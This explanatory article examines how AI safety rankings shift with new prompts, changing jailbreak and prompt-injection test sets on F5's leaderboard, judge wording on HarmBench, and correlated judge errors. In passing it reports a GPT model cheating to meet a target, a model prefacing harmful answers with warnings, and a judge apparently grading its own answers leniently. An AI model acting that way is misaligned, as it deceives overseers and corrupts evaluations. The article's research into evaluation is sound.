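The tests also measure different skills, so a model family can improve on one test while getting worse on another. GPT models became better at refusing plainly harmful orders to a robot, but GPT-5.5 was more willing than GPT-5.1 to cheat to meet a target. A company may train its models more for refusing harmful orders than for doing legitimate work honestly under pressure, or the reverse.

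### New prompts of the same kind

Fixed prompts make model generations comparable, but they become less reliable over time. Companies may train on them, and an attack that worked on one model often fails on another for reasons unrelated to general safety. When Mitra replayed the attacks found for one Gemma generation on the other three, they succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Attacks tuned to a newer model also mostly failed on older ones, which made the older models look safe. Leaderboards that change their attacks every month avoid this problem, but their rankings may then change because the prompts did.

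*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) measured how much new prompts alone change a ranking. An AI model wrote harmful requests based on a database of real incidents involving AI, and the researchers kept those that best separated a set of other models. The study, which covered 24 models, compared the resulting ranking with that of aiXamine, an existing leaderboard that averages nine fixed safety tests. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (tau = −0.016). Among the 14 models in the main comparison, Qwen3.5-27B ranked last on the fixed tests and third on the new prompts.

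The prompts' age explains only part of this. Seven of the nine fixed tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the new prompts do, and the other two check whether its output contains harmful language. Models that scored better on those two tended to rank lower on the new prompts. With only the seven refusal tests, tau rises to 0.67 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.84), so the fixed tests and the new prompts still rank about one pair of models in six in opposite order.

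Deniz and colleagues think safety leaderboards generally err by mixing different skills in one average. Their check on HELM Safety, the five-benchmark ranking described earlier, gives this view only mixed support. On ten shared models, HELM Safety's overall average agreed with the new ranking slightly better than its refusal tests alone did (0.60 against 0.51), although one component, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, tended to rank the models in the opposite order. On the same ten models, aiXamine's agreement with the new ranking was 0.47, so the near-zero result may also depend on which models are included.

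Random variation in the prompts doesn't fully explain the remaining disagreement. When the team generated the new safety test three times from scratch, the rankings agreed with one another at a tau of about 0.93, compared with 0.67 between the old and new refusal tests. A second AI judge also gave nearly the same order (0.86), though judges don't always agree so well. The amount of disagreement also depends on the topic. On questions that test whether models make up facts, the top four models kept the same places on old and new items.

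New prompts can also reveal gaps that a saturated test hides. The smallest and largest Gemma 3 models scored almost the same on the fixed tests, at 93.3% and 92.2%, but on the new prompts the smallest scored 93.8% and the largest 85.5%. Some widening is inevitable because the team chose prompts that separate models, but that doesn't explain why the larger model scored lower. In a separate set of attacks, the larger model often added an ethical warning and then gave the harmful answer in full.

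On the refusal tests, new prompts changed the ranking of the same models (tau 0.67) about as much as a new generation of models changed the ranking of model families on ODCV-Bench (tau 0.75). The comparison is rough because the two rankings cover different models, but either cause could produce a drop in tau of that size.

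## A monthly security ranking with changing attacks

F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, tests many of the same models every month with a changing set of attacks. Its leaderboard can therefore shift because the models changed or because the test did, whereas studies with fixed prompts keep the test constant. Readers can still make a reasonable guess from the published scores about which of these caused a given month's shift.

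### What F5 measures

The leaderboard ranks models by the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which runs from 0 to 100. Higher scores mean better resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input). Unlike a plain attack success rate, CASI accounts for how much damage an attack could do and how much effort and computing power it needs, according to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025). Two models that fail equally often can therefore get different scores if one fails against a simple request and the other only against an elaborate attack.

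F5 acquired the leaderboard when it bought CalypsoAI, a firm that had built a large library of attacks and was adding more than 10,000 prompts to it each month. A companion list, the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), uses AI agents as attackers that adapt over many steps and try to compromise a whole system, for example by extracting private data from it.

F5 also sells AI Guardrails, which restricts what AI systems may do, and AI Red Team, which attacks customers' systems to find weaknesses. The company benefits if customers believe a model's security can change without warning. This is a reason to compare its explanations with its scores, though it doesn't mean the scores are wrong.

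### Ten months of rankings

F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) archives the monthly top tens. F5 Labs doesn't publish Kendall's tau, so the values below are new calculations from its scores, using only models that appear in both top tens.

| Months compared | Shared models | Reversed pairs | Tau | Average score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2025 | 6 | 1 of 15 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
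| November to December | 8 | 2 of 28 | 0.86 | +0.5 |
| December to January 2026 | 9 | 2 of 36 | 0.86 | +0.5 |
| January to March | 8 | 4 of 28 | 0.68 | +0.6 |
| March to April | 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | +0.9 |
| April to May | 6 | 1 of 15 | 0.87 | −0.2 |
| May to June | 7 | 6 of 21 | 0.43 | −10.7 |
| June to July | 6 | 1 of 15 | 0.87 | +2.5 |
| July to August | 6 | 1 of 15 | 0.87 | +9.6 |

Two models tied in January, so that pair counts as neither kept nor reversed. February is missing because the archived CASI table for that month is an exact copy of April's. F5 Labs' *AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than AI Security* (2026), the commentary for February, reports that MiniMax M2 had just moved into the top tier, but the archived table doesn't include that model. The series ends in August because F5 Labs' front page still showed the August analysis in early October.

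Six of the nine values are 0.86 or 0.87. With six models, 0.87 means that one pair reversed, the smallest change tau can measure. Two of the three lower values also make the change look larger than it was. March and April have only three models in common, and the pair that swapped, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had been 0.03 points apart. Between January and March, three of the four reversals were among Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which all scored between 95.4 and 97.9 in both months. F5 Labs gives no margins of error, but gaps this small are unlikely to be reliable.

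The order doesn't seem to have drifted much over the autumn and winter either. November's ranking has an agreement of 0.86 with January's, no lower than with December's, and 0.80 with March's, where one pair among five models is reversed. This looks more like closely ranked models swapping places than steady change, but there are too few models to rule out a slow drift.

The top-ranked model changed six times in the ten months, but it was always an Anthropic model. In five of those changes, the new leader was a new entry.

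### What the top tens leave out

The published lists don't always contain the ten highest scores. *The Small Model Cliff* (2026), F5 Labs' commentary for May, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an April score of 98.43. That is higher than the 98.30 of the listed leader, Haiku 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 isn't in April's top ten. F5 Labs apparently removed some older models from the list, which would explain why the March and April lists share so few models.

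Models also drop out of the top ten when their scores fall sharply. Between April and May, xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 89.61 to 68.64 and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 86.44 to 57.09. Neither made May's top ten, so that month's tau excludes both. Including them barely changes tau, which is 0.86 for the eight models, because both were already near the bottom of the group and could fall only a few places.

### The fall in June and the rebound in August

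Before June, no shared model's score had changed by as much as five points between consecutive usable lists. In June, all seven scores fell, by an average of 10.7 points. Haiku 4.5 dropped from 98.32 to 93.63 but stayed first. Qwen3.5-122B, one of Alibaba's larger models, dropped from 91.03 to 73.31 and went from fifth to last among the seven. GPT-5.4 Mini lost only 4 points and rose from last to third.

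This is the only large reordering in the series. Two unrelated orders of seven models would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, so much of May's ranking was lost. But the companies, ranked by their best model on the list, were in the same order both months, with Anthropic first, then OpenAI, then Alibaba.

In August the scores of all six shared models went back up, by an average of 9.6 points, and only one pair changed places. For two more models outside the top ten, F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) gives the July scores and F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap; Security Is Not* (2026) gives the August scores. The last column of the table shows how much of each model's distance from a perfect 100 remained in August.

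| Model | July | August | Share of the July shortfall remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 83.68 | 94.65 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 82.68 | 92.37 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81.13 | 93.18 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 76.08 | 91.68 | 35% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 46.58 | 74.65 | 47% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | 35% |

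Six of the eight models, from five companies, reduced their shortfall from a perfect score by almost exactly the same fraction. Grok 4.3 gained 54 points and Sonnet 5 gained fewer than 5, but each still had about a third of its shortfall left. It is very hard to see how separate improvements by five companies could produce this pattern, but a change in the test easily could. If F5 Labs had tripled the number of attacks by adding ones that every model resists, and had weighted all attacks equally, every shortfall would have shrunk to a third. A new scoring formula could have the same effect.

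In June, the same pattern seems to run in reverse, though less uniformly. The shortfalls of Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Nano and the two largest Qwen3.5 models on the list each grew by a factor of 2.9 to 3.0. The factor was 3.8 for Haiku 4.5, 1.9 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.3 for GPT-5.4 Mini. All six reversals in June involve Qwen3.5-27B or GPT-5.4 Mini, whose shortfalls grew by the smallest factors. By August, three of the four models on both the May and August lists had returned to within a point of their May scores.

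These ratios need some caution because the pattern only became visible after the fact. CASI also isn't a plain failure rate, so a shortfall of 10 doesn't mean that 10% of attacks succeeded. But the direction in which the scores moved doesn't depend on the ratios. Among updates with more than three shared models, every score moved the same way only in June and August.

### Models that can't change by themselves

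Open-weight models provide a better check because a company can't alter the copies that other people have downloaded. If such a model's score jumps, the likely cause is a change in the test or in how the testers ran the model.

Nemotron-3 Ultra and GLM-5.2, which F5 Labs describes as open-weight, gained 11 and 28 points respectively in August. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS 120b scored between 72.8 and 75.8 whenever it made the list from September 2025 to April 2026, then 64.3 in June. F5 Labs calls the smallest Qwen3.5 models open-weight but doesn't say whether the 122B model, which fell steeply, is also open-weight. The 4B model, near the small end of the family, fell from 80 in May to 58 in the following months.

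An open model can behave differently from one test to the next even if its weights stay fixed. Testers often reach open models through a hosting service, which can add a filter, change the standing instructions or compress the model to save money. Such a change might explain one odd result, but it wouldn't explain a similar shift across models from several companies unless F5 Labs reached them all through the same service. In that case, the shift would still come from how F5 Labs ran the test.

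The agentic scores also suggest that Alibaba did not weaken its models' safeguards. In June, the CASI scores of three Qwen3.5 models fell by 11 to 18 points, but their ARS results rose by about half a point to a little over one point. Weaker safeguards would probably have made the models easier for agents to attack as well. This is only supporting evidence, because the two scores measure different kinds of resistance.

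F5 Labs has attributed a general fall in scores to new attacks before. In August 2025 it first used an attack set written entirely by AI agents, and reported that this lowered average CASI scores by 12.5%. The weaker models lost more, with Llama 3.1 405B down almost 7 points and Claude Sonnet 4 down less than one. But the eight models on both lists kept the same order, so tau was 1. A harder test can lower every score without changing the ranking, though the one in June 2026 apparently changed the ranking too.

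It isn't clear what changed. F5 Labs' *Topic Bridge* (2026), the June commentary, announces a new attack and notes that all models in its chart declined, but doesn't connect the two. One new attack probably doesn't explain the decline by itself, because F5 Labs also announced new attacks in May and July, and scores didn't fall together in either month. A change in the mix of attacks, in how F5 Labs weights them or in the judge would explain it better.

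### F5's own explanation

An F5 post promoting AI Red Team (2026) offers a different explanation, saying that a model that scores around 93 can score 73 to 77 a couple of months later "simply because the underlying model shifted". The post doesn't name a model, but the figures resemble the June drops of GPT-5.4 Nano and the two largest Qwen3.5 models on the list. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) bases this view on the fact that providers can silently change a model without changing its name.

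Providers do make such changes, and some of F5's data fit the explanation well. GPT-5 scored 82 in January, fell to the low-to-mid 50s in February, and was back in the 80s by April. GPT-5.2, from the same company, varied by only 1.6 points from February to May. A general change in the test would probably have moved both models' scores, so something specific to GPT-5 probably changed. It may have been the model or the settings under which F5 Labs ran it.

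The settings are a plausible explanation, given the results for another OpenAI model. GPT-5.5 rose by 13 points between June and July, which F5 Labs called the month's most dramatic improvement. But its listed capability also rose, from 38.4% to 50.4%, while that of the other five models listed in both months fell. Judging by the cost figures, its price had also gone up about three and a half times. The June and July entries may well describe different configurations, or F5 Labs may have corrected a mistake.

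For June, F5's explanation fits poorly with an argument F5 Labs made a month earlier. *The Small Model Cliff* compared models that providers update silently with releases that carry a date in their name, and found the dated ones much steadier. Six dated Claude releases, each tested over three or four months, had all stayed within 2.5 points. Haiku 4.5, one of the six, had a range of 1.6 points, but it then lost 4.7 in June and regained 4.9 in August. If a dated release is a fixed reference point, as F5 Labs argued, a sudden change in its score suggests that the test changed. Anthropic could have changed a filter around the model, but that wouldn't explain why its competitors' scores moved at the same time.

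*The authority trap* also gives Qwen3.5-4B two CASI scores in separate passages, 80 from the May tests and 58 from later ones. It uses the first to show how much two sizes of one model can differ and the second to show how much CASI and ARS can differ. The article doesn't mention that the model's score fell by 22 points between the tests.

The shared movements in June and August were therefore probably due to changes in the test. The isolated falls of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax M2.5 in May are harder to explain. The six models that stayed on the list that month moved by less than 3 points each, so the test can't have become much harder for every model. But F5 Labs had just added an attack, and a new attack can lower some models' scores much more than others'.

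F5 Labs could answer these questions with little extra work. Whenever it changes the attacks, it could run the old and new sets on the same models in the same week and publish both scores. It could also keep a stored copy of an open-weight model and test it every month under identical settings. Since the model would stay the same, any large change in its score would have to come from the test.

### Comparing Grok across months

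Taken at face value, the tables show a 73-point regression at xAI, from 89.61 for Grok 4.20 in April to 16.25 for its successor, Grok 4.3, in July.

The April score belongs to the version of Grok 4.20 that answers without an extended reasoning step. The same version scored 68.64 in May and 51.95 in June. Grok 4.3 scored 26.99 in the June test, about 25 points lower. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 9.18 that month, about 18 points below Grok 4.3. In August, Grok 4.3 scored 70.28. The 73-point figure combines a choice of version with three months of changes in the model, the test or both, though xAI's scores would have changed a good deal even if the test had stayed the same.

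In April, F5 Labs doubted whether Grok's high score would last, since xAI might only have rewritten the model's standing instructions. F5 Labs was less careful about dates in its later commentaries. In August, it compared the new Grok 4.5, at 45.20, with Grok 4.3, at 70.28, but didn't mention that Grok 4.3 had scored 16.25 a month earlier.

Broader conclusions from a single edition can be just as fragile. In October 2025, a Grok 4 variant with reasoning scored 10 points higher than the version without it, and F5 Labs took this as a sign that reasoning makes models more secure. In June 2026, F5 Labs reported that reasoning versions reliably score worse, with Grok 4.20 as the most extreme case. Both statements may be correct for the models and attacks of their month, but they don't support a general rule about reasoning.

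### Scores that didn't move at all

The ARS tables have the opposite problem. Microsoft's small model Phi-4 scored 92.28 in May 2025 and 90.63 in June, then 87.34 in all twelve tables from July 2025 to June 2026. Its CASI score, however, changed every month from July to December 2025, ranging from 76.20 to 80.83.

Phi-4 was typical. In the six ARS updates from December 2025 to May 2026, models from the previous top ten reappeared 45 times, and each time the model's score matched its previous one to two decimal places. The attacking agents adapt as they go, so even an unchanged model should get a slightly different score in each new run. F5 Labs almost certainly carried the old scores forward.

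Reusing an expensive result is fine if readers can see how old it is, but each table has only one update date for all its rows. F5's February 2026 press release quoted an analyst as saying that F5 Labs updates both rankings every month. That same month, F5 Labs wrote that a new attack now counted towards both CASI and ARS, yet all ten ARS scores in the February table were the same as in January.

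Any two models whose scores F5 Labs reprinted from an earlier month have a tau of 1, which looks the same as a very stable ranking. Some of the stability may have been real, because when new scores appeared in July, the six models from June's list had each moved by less than a point and kept their order.

Reprinting old scores can also create a jump when a new test replaces them. Claude Opus 4.5 stood at 98.05 in every ARS table from December to March, then left the top ten and reappeared in August at 88.71. Sonnet 4.5 went from 95.01 to 88.62 over the same period, and Haiku 4.5 moved from third of the three in March to first. These changes appear in the August results, but the models or the attacks could have changed at any time since F5 Labs had last tested the models.

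## How AI judges decide the order on HarmBench

Unlike F5 Labs, Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the models and requests fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered the 400 text requests in HarmBench once. An AI judge scored the same stored responses under 12 wordings of its instructions.

### Twelve wordings, one judge

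The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. All twelve wordings define a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. Six wordings tell the judge to check a response claim by claim, and six ask for a single overall verdict. Half of each group give the judge a persona, such as a senior AI safety evaluator, and the other half only state the task. That makes four kinds of instruction, with three versions of each. Zhang discarded the 4.6% of verdicts that a program couldn't read, which left 27,485.

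DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of that range came from the phrasing of the judge's prompt, not from the persona or the claim-by-claim method. The rate was 20.3% when the prompt said "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it said "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

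The third version of each kind was always the strictest for DeepSeek. Zhang suggests that descriptions such as "seasoned content safety specialist" make the judge more severe, but the third versions without a persona were at least as strict, so that can't be the whole explanation. The paper reproduces only the opening instructions of the prompt, so the cause may be in the rest.

The table gives the harmful-response rates under three of the 12 wordings. The lenient one combines a persona with claim-by-claim judging, the middle one combines a persona with an overall verdict, and the strict one is the "Determine whether" wording.

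| Model | Lenient wording | Middle wording | Strict wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 11.6% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 29.0% | 37.5% |

The lenient and strict wordings produce DeepSeek's lowest and highest rates, but all six models rank in the same order under both, so tau between them is 1. The middle wording reverses one of the 15 pairs, so its tau with each of the others is 0.87. From the lenient to the middle wording, Sonnet's rate rises by 12.0 points and GLM-5's by 6.7, which moves GLM-5 ahead by 1.8 points, or about seven responses out of 400.

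Tau averages 0.89 over all pairs of wordings, so fewer than one pair of models in 15 changes order on average. The gaps between models are much less stable. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 are nearly tied under the lenient wording, but Kimi's rate is more than three times GPT-4.1's under the strict one.

### Disagreeing about responses, agreeing about the order

The 12 wordings disagreed about individual responses much more than they disagreed about the ranking. Zhang measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two judges with the agreement that chance would produce:

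κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of responses on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each flagged responses randomly at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges score 100 responses each from Ash, Birch and Cedar. The lenient judge flags 5, 10 and 15 of them. The strict judge flags those same responses and as many others, for totals of 10, 20 and 30. They disagree on 30 of the 300 responses, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. The lenient judge flags 10% overall and the strict one 20%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.74. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or 0.62, which most researchers would call moderate or fairly good. Both judges still rank Ash first, Birch second and Cedar third.

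Zhang's average kappa with Sonnet as the judge was also 0.62. The match is a coincidence, but the mechanism is similar. A judge that is stricter with every model raises all the scores and changes few ranks. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before they answer, reports much the same result. Its three AI safety judges agreed with one another at kappas of 0.47 to 0.66, but the overall trends were generally the same whichever judge was used.

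The order of models is less reliable when judges are stricter with some models than with others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Which places are secure

Zhang also ran a bootstrap with 1,000 redraws of the 400 requests. A pair of models counted as reversed in a redraw if the safer model differed between at least two of the 12 wordings. GLM-5 and Sonnet reversed in 83.6% of redraws, Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%, and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax in 51.5%.

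These percentages make the order look less stable than it is, because a pair counts as changing order even if only one wording reverses it. On the original requests, Sonnet is safer than GLM-5 under nine wordings, GLM-5 is safer under two, and they tie under one. Two wordings picked at random would put the pair in opposite orders about 27% of the time.

Only DeepSeek's place as the least safe model is secure under every wording. It reversed with any other model in at most 1% of redraws. Zhang also describes MiniMax's place as the safest model as stable, but MiniMax and GPT-4.1 reversed in 51.5% of redraws. MiniMax is clearly first when the judge gives an overall verdict, with a rate of at most 0.5% against at least 3.9% for GPT-4.1. When the judge goes claim by claim, the two are close, and under one wording they tie at 4.2%. A slightly different set of requests can easily break that tie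 in GPT-4.1's favour.

### The part played by copyright

The judge's wording mattered far more on requests for copyrighted text than on any other type. The harmful-response rate for copyrighted text changed by 39.6 points between wordings, compared with 5.4 points for misinformation, the next most sensitive category. The rate for harassment didn't change because the judge never flagged a response.

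Copyright requests make up 100 of the 400, so a swing of 39.6 points among them can move the overall rate by 9.9 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate moved by 11.9 points between the most lenient wording and the strictest, so copyright could account for about four fifths of the movement. Zhang thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The definition of harm probably adds to the problem, because "actionable information" fits a request for malware better than a request for song lyrics.

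HarmBench's official scoring doesn't have this weakness. According to *HarmBench* (2024), a program checks copyright responses for the protected text, and a specially trained model judges only the other categories. Zhang's large swings therefore apply to people who use the HarmBench requests with their own general-purpose judge, and much less to the official scoring. A ranking on the 300 non-copyright requests would show whether Sonnet and GLM-5 still change places.

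### When the judge is also a contestant

In a second experiment, Zhang kept the 12 wordings but divided them among three judges. Sonnet and MiniMax M2 used four each, and GLM-5 used the four third versions. The average kappa fell to 0.47 and the average tau to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs out of 15. The wordings were the same as before, so the change of judges probably caused the extra reversals.

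Sonnet was the strictest of the three judges when the wordings were the same. In the first experiment, it flagged an average of 17.0% of responses with GLM-5's four wordings and 11.6% with the four that MiniMax later used. Zhang reports that GLM-5 flagged more responses (14.2%) than MiniMax (8.6%) or Sonnet (7.9%), but GLM-5 had the four strictest wordings.

All three judges were also among the six models in the ranking, so each scored its own responses. An appendix table may show how this affected the scores. The table is supposed to show whether unreadable verdicts affected the main experiment, but its largest and average swings match those of the three-judge experiment. If its figures come from the three-judge experiment, five of the six models had nearly the same swing as when Sonnet judged alone, while GLM-5's fell from 18.6 points to 6.4. Sonnet's lowest rate for GLM-5 was 7.9%, so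 in that case GLM-5 can't have given itself more than 14.3%. Sonnet had given it between 21.1% and 26.6% with the same strict wordings.

This looks like leniency by GLM-5 towards its own answers, which would explain some of the extra reversals. The match between the tables could be a coincidence, though, and GLM-5 might have been right about its responses. Zhang acknowledges that nobody checked the verdicts against human labels, so the experiment shows that the wordings give different results but not which wording is best.

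### How often judges are right

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that HarmBench's own trained judge matched human labels on 82.5% of a set of responses labelled for HarmBench.

A judge's rate of agreement with human labels depends heavily on which responses are in the sample. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses, 100 it had flagged as harmful and 100 it had passed. It was wrong about only one of the flagged responses, but 13 of those it had passed were harmful. If it flagged 5% of another model's responses and 13% of the rest were also harmful, that model's true harmful rate would be about 17%.

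*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four common safety judges did little better than chance at matching human labellers' verdicts on thousands of responses to HarmBench requests. The labellers saw only responses that another AI judge had already flagged. This left out the easy refusals, so the result shows how the judges perform on difficult cases rather than on a whole benchmark.

Human annotators also disagree. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study of national security risks, agreement between two human annotators on kinds of harm had a kappa of 0.57. Human labels are still the best available check, but they won't always show which of two closely ranked models should rank higher.

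### Consistent and wrong

Researchers often call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it should. A judge can easily be reliable without being valid. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had several AI models classify a mix of harmful and harmless items as safe or unsafe. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items as unsafe, while OLMo-2 7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both models' error rates barely changed across runs with different random seeds.

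Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on choosing the better of two answers. The tests covered the quality of answers in general, not only safety. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on the MT-Bench questions, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench items and 37% of the items in JudgeBench, a harder test, so its verdicts depended partly on the order of the answers.

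Norman and colleagues also ranked the judges by kappa on three benchmarks. MT-Bench compares their choices with expert preferences, JudgeBench uses questions with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench uses pairs in which one answer is already marked as better. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Calculated from the published ranks, tau between JudgeBench and RewardBench is 0.72, but MT-Bench's tau with them is only 0.36 and 0.33. The 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench were all between 0.38 and 0.51, close enough that small changes could reorder them. Matching people's preferences may also be a different skill from spotting errors. Either way, a leaderboard that picks its judge for a high MT-Bench score may not get one that is good at finding mistakes.

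Chance agreement explains only part of why judges that agreed with the experts about 85% of the time on MT-Bench had kappas near 0.48, contrary to one of the main claims in Norman and colleagues' paper. They put chance agreement at about one third, but at that rate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because they left ties out of the percentage and apparently kept them in the kappa.

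### Judges that make the same mistakes

Replacing one unreliable judge with a vote among several works well if the judges make different mistakes, but AI models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched.

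A judge that makes the same errors as the models it grades can distort their ranking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the judge marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. Weaker models therefore scored too high, especially those from the judge's own company. Stronger models scored too low because the judge marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. This pulls the models' scores closer together and makes ties more likely.

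Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

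n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For three judges, the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60 and a majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average panel member. Adding the three Gemini models and five weaker open-weight models raised the vote's accuracy from 68% to 71% on the safety pairs but lowered it from 93.3% to 91.5% on the original 400.

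Larger panels don't necessarily help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges at judging whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some of the errors may be defensible minority readings, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences that people read differently.

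None of these judges had seen another's verdict, so they didn't make the same mistakes by deferring to one another. Judges also share mistakes when they assess harm. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes ten responses that people had labelled harmful but a safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one.

Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence can therefore make a statistical tie look like a real lead. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, each with one better answer, and had ten judges vote on every pair. The better answers won by a statistically significant margin in 79% of the samples when the 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but in only 52% when each pair was counted once. The difference was almost as large on factual questions but nearly vanished on mathematics. A safety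 leaderboard with several judges can avoid the error by combining their votes into one score per response before running a bootstrap.

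## SWE-bench and deference between evaluators

AI judges can make the same mistakes without seeing one another's verdicts. Evaluators who do see what others have decided can also go wrong together through deference, which here means adopting another evaluator's verdict or choice of test in place of one's own evidence. Each evaluator may have a good reason to defer. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how a long run of identical decisions can rest on very little information. Economists call this an information cascade.

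### How a cascade starts and ends

Suppose several evaluators decide, one after another, whether to adopt a new benchmark, which is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each examines it privately and reaches a finding that is right 70% of the time. Later evaluators can see whether earlier ones adopted the benchmark, but not what they found. If the evidence is balanced, an evaluator tosses a coin.

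Ana decides first. She has only her own finding, so she follows it. If she adopts the benchmark, everyone can infer that she found it sound. Ben decides next. If he also finds it sound, he adopts it. If he finds it flawed, his finding and Ana's cancel out, so he tosses a coin.

Suppose Ben adopts it too, and then Cleo finds it flawed. For her, the odds that the benchmark is sound are

(0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.31.

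The left-hand fraction, for Ana's finding, cancels the right-hand one, for Cleo's. This leaves Ben's decision, which is weaker evidence than a finding because he may have tossed a coin. In this position, he adopts a sound benchmark 85% of the time (the 70% of cases where he finds it sound, plus half of the other 30%) and a flawed one 65% of the time. The ratio of these percentages gives odds of 1.31 to 1, or a 57% chance that the benchmark is sound. Cleo should therefore adopt it, despite her own evidence against it.

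Dev decides after Cleo and knows that she would have adopted the benchmark whatever she found. He learns nothing from her decision, so he faces the same odds and also adopts it whatever he finds. Everyone after him does the same, so a hundred adoptions provide no more evidence than Ana's and Ben's.

Ana and Ben both choose correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%, and both choose wrongly with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. The other 21% of the time they choose differently, their findings cancel, and Cleo and Dev start afresh. The herd therefore ends up wrong with probability 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. This is only slightly better than the 30% error rate of one person working alone. A majority vote among nine people who hadn't seen one another's choices would be wrong about 10% of the time. If Ben always trusted his own finding when the evidence was balanced, instead of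 flipping a coin, the herd would be wrong about 16% of the time.

A cascade is also easy to break, however many people have joined it. If a published audit finds the benchmark flawed, and such audits are right 70% of the time, the next evaluators will start using their own findings again. If audits are right at least 88% of the time, everyone should drop the benchmark immediately, even people who privately found it sound. A cascade should therefore stay stable for a long time and then reverse abruptly.

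All this depends on evaluators seeing each other's decisions but not the reasons for them. If Ana and Ben had published their findings, later evaluators could have added their own, and the group would almost certainly have reached the right answer eventually.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch recognised that people also conform for reasons other than cascades, such as fear of a penalty for standing out or the benefit of doing what others do. The benefit is large for benchmarks, since a score is much more useful when it can be compared with competitors' scores on the same test. A company might therefore report results on a test it knows to be flawed, without deferring to anyone about the test's quality.

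### The two SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. Each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. Many problems in the original 2023 benchmark were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024, it published 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified. This is a capability benchmark, but OpenAI also used it to track coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

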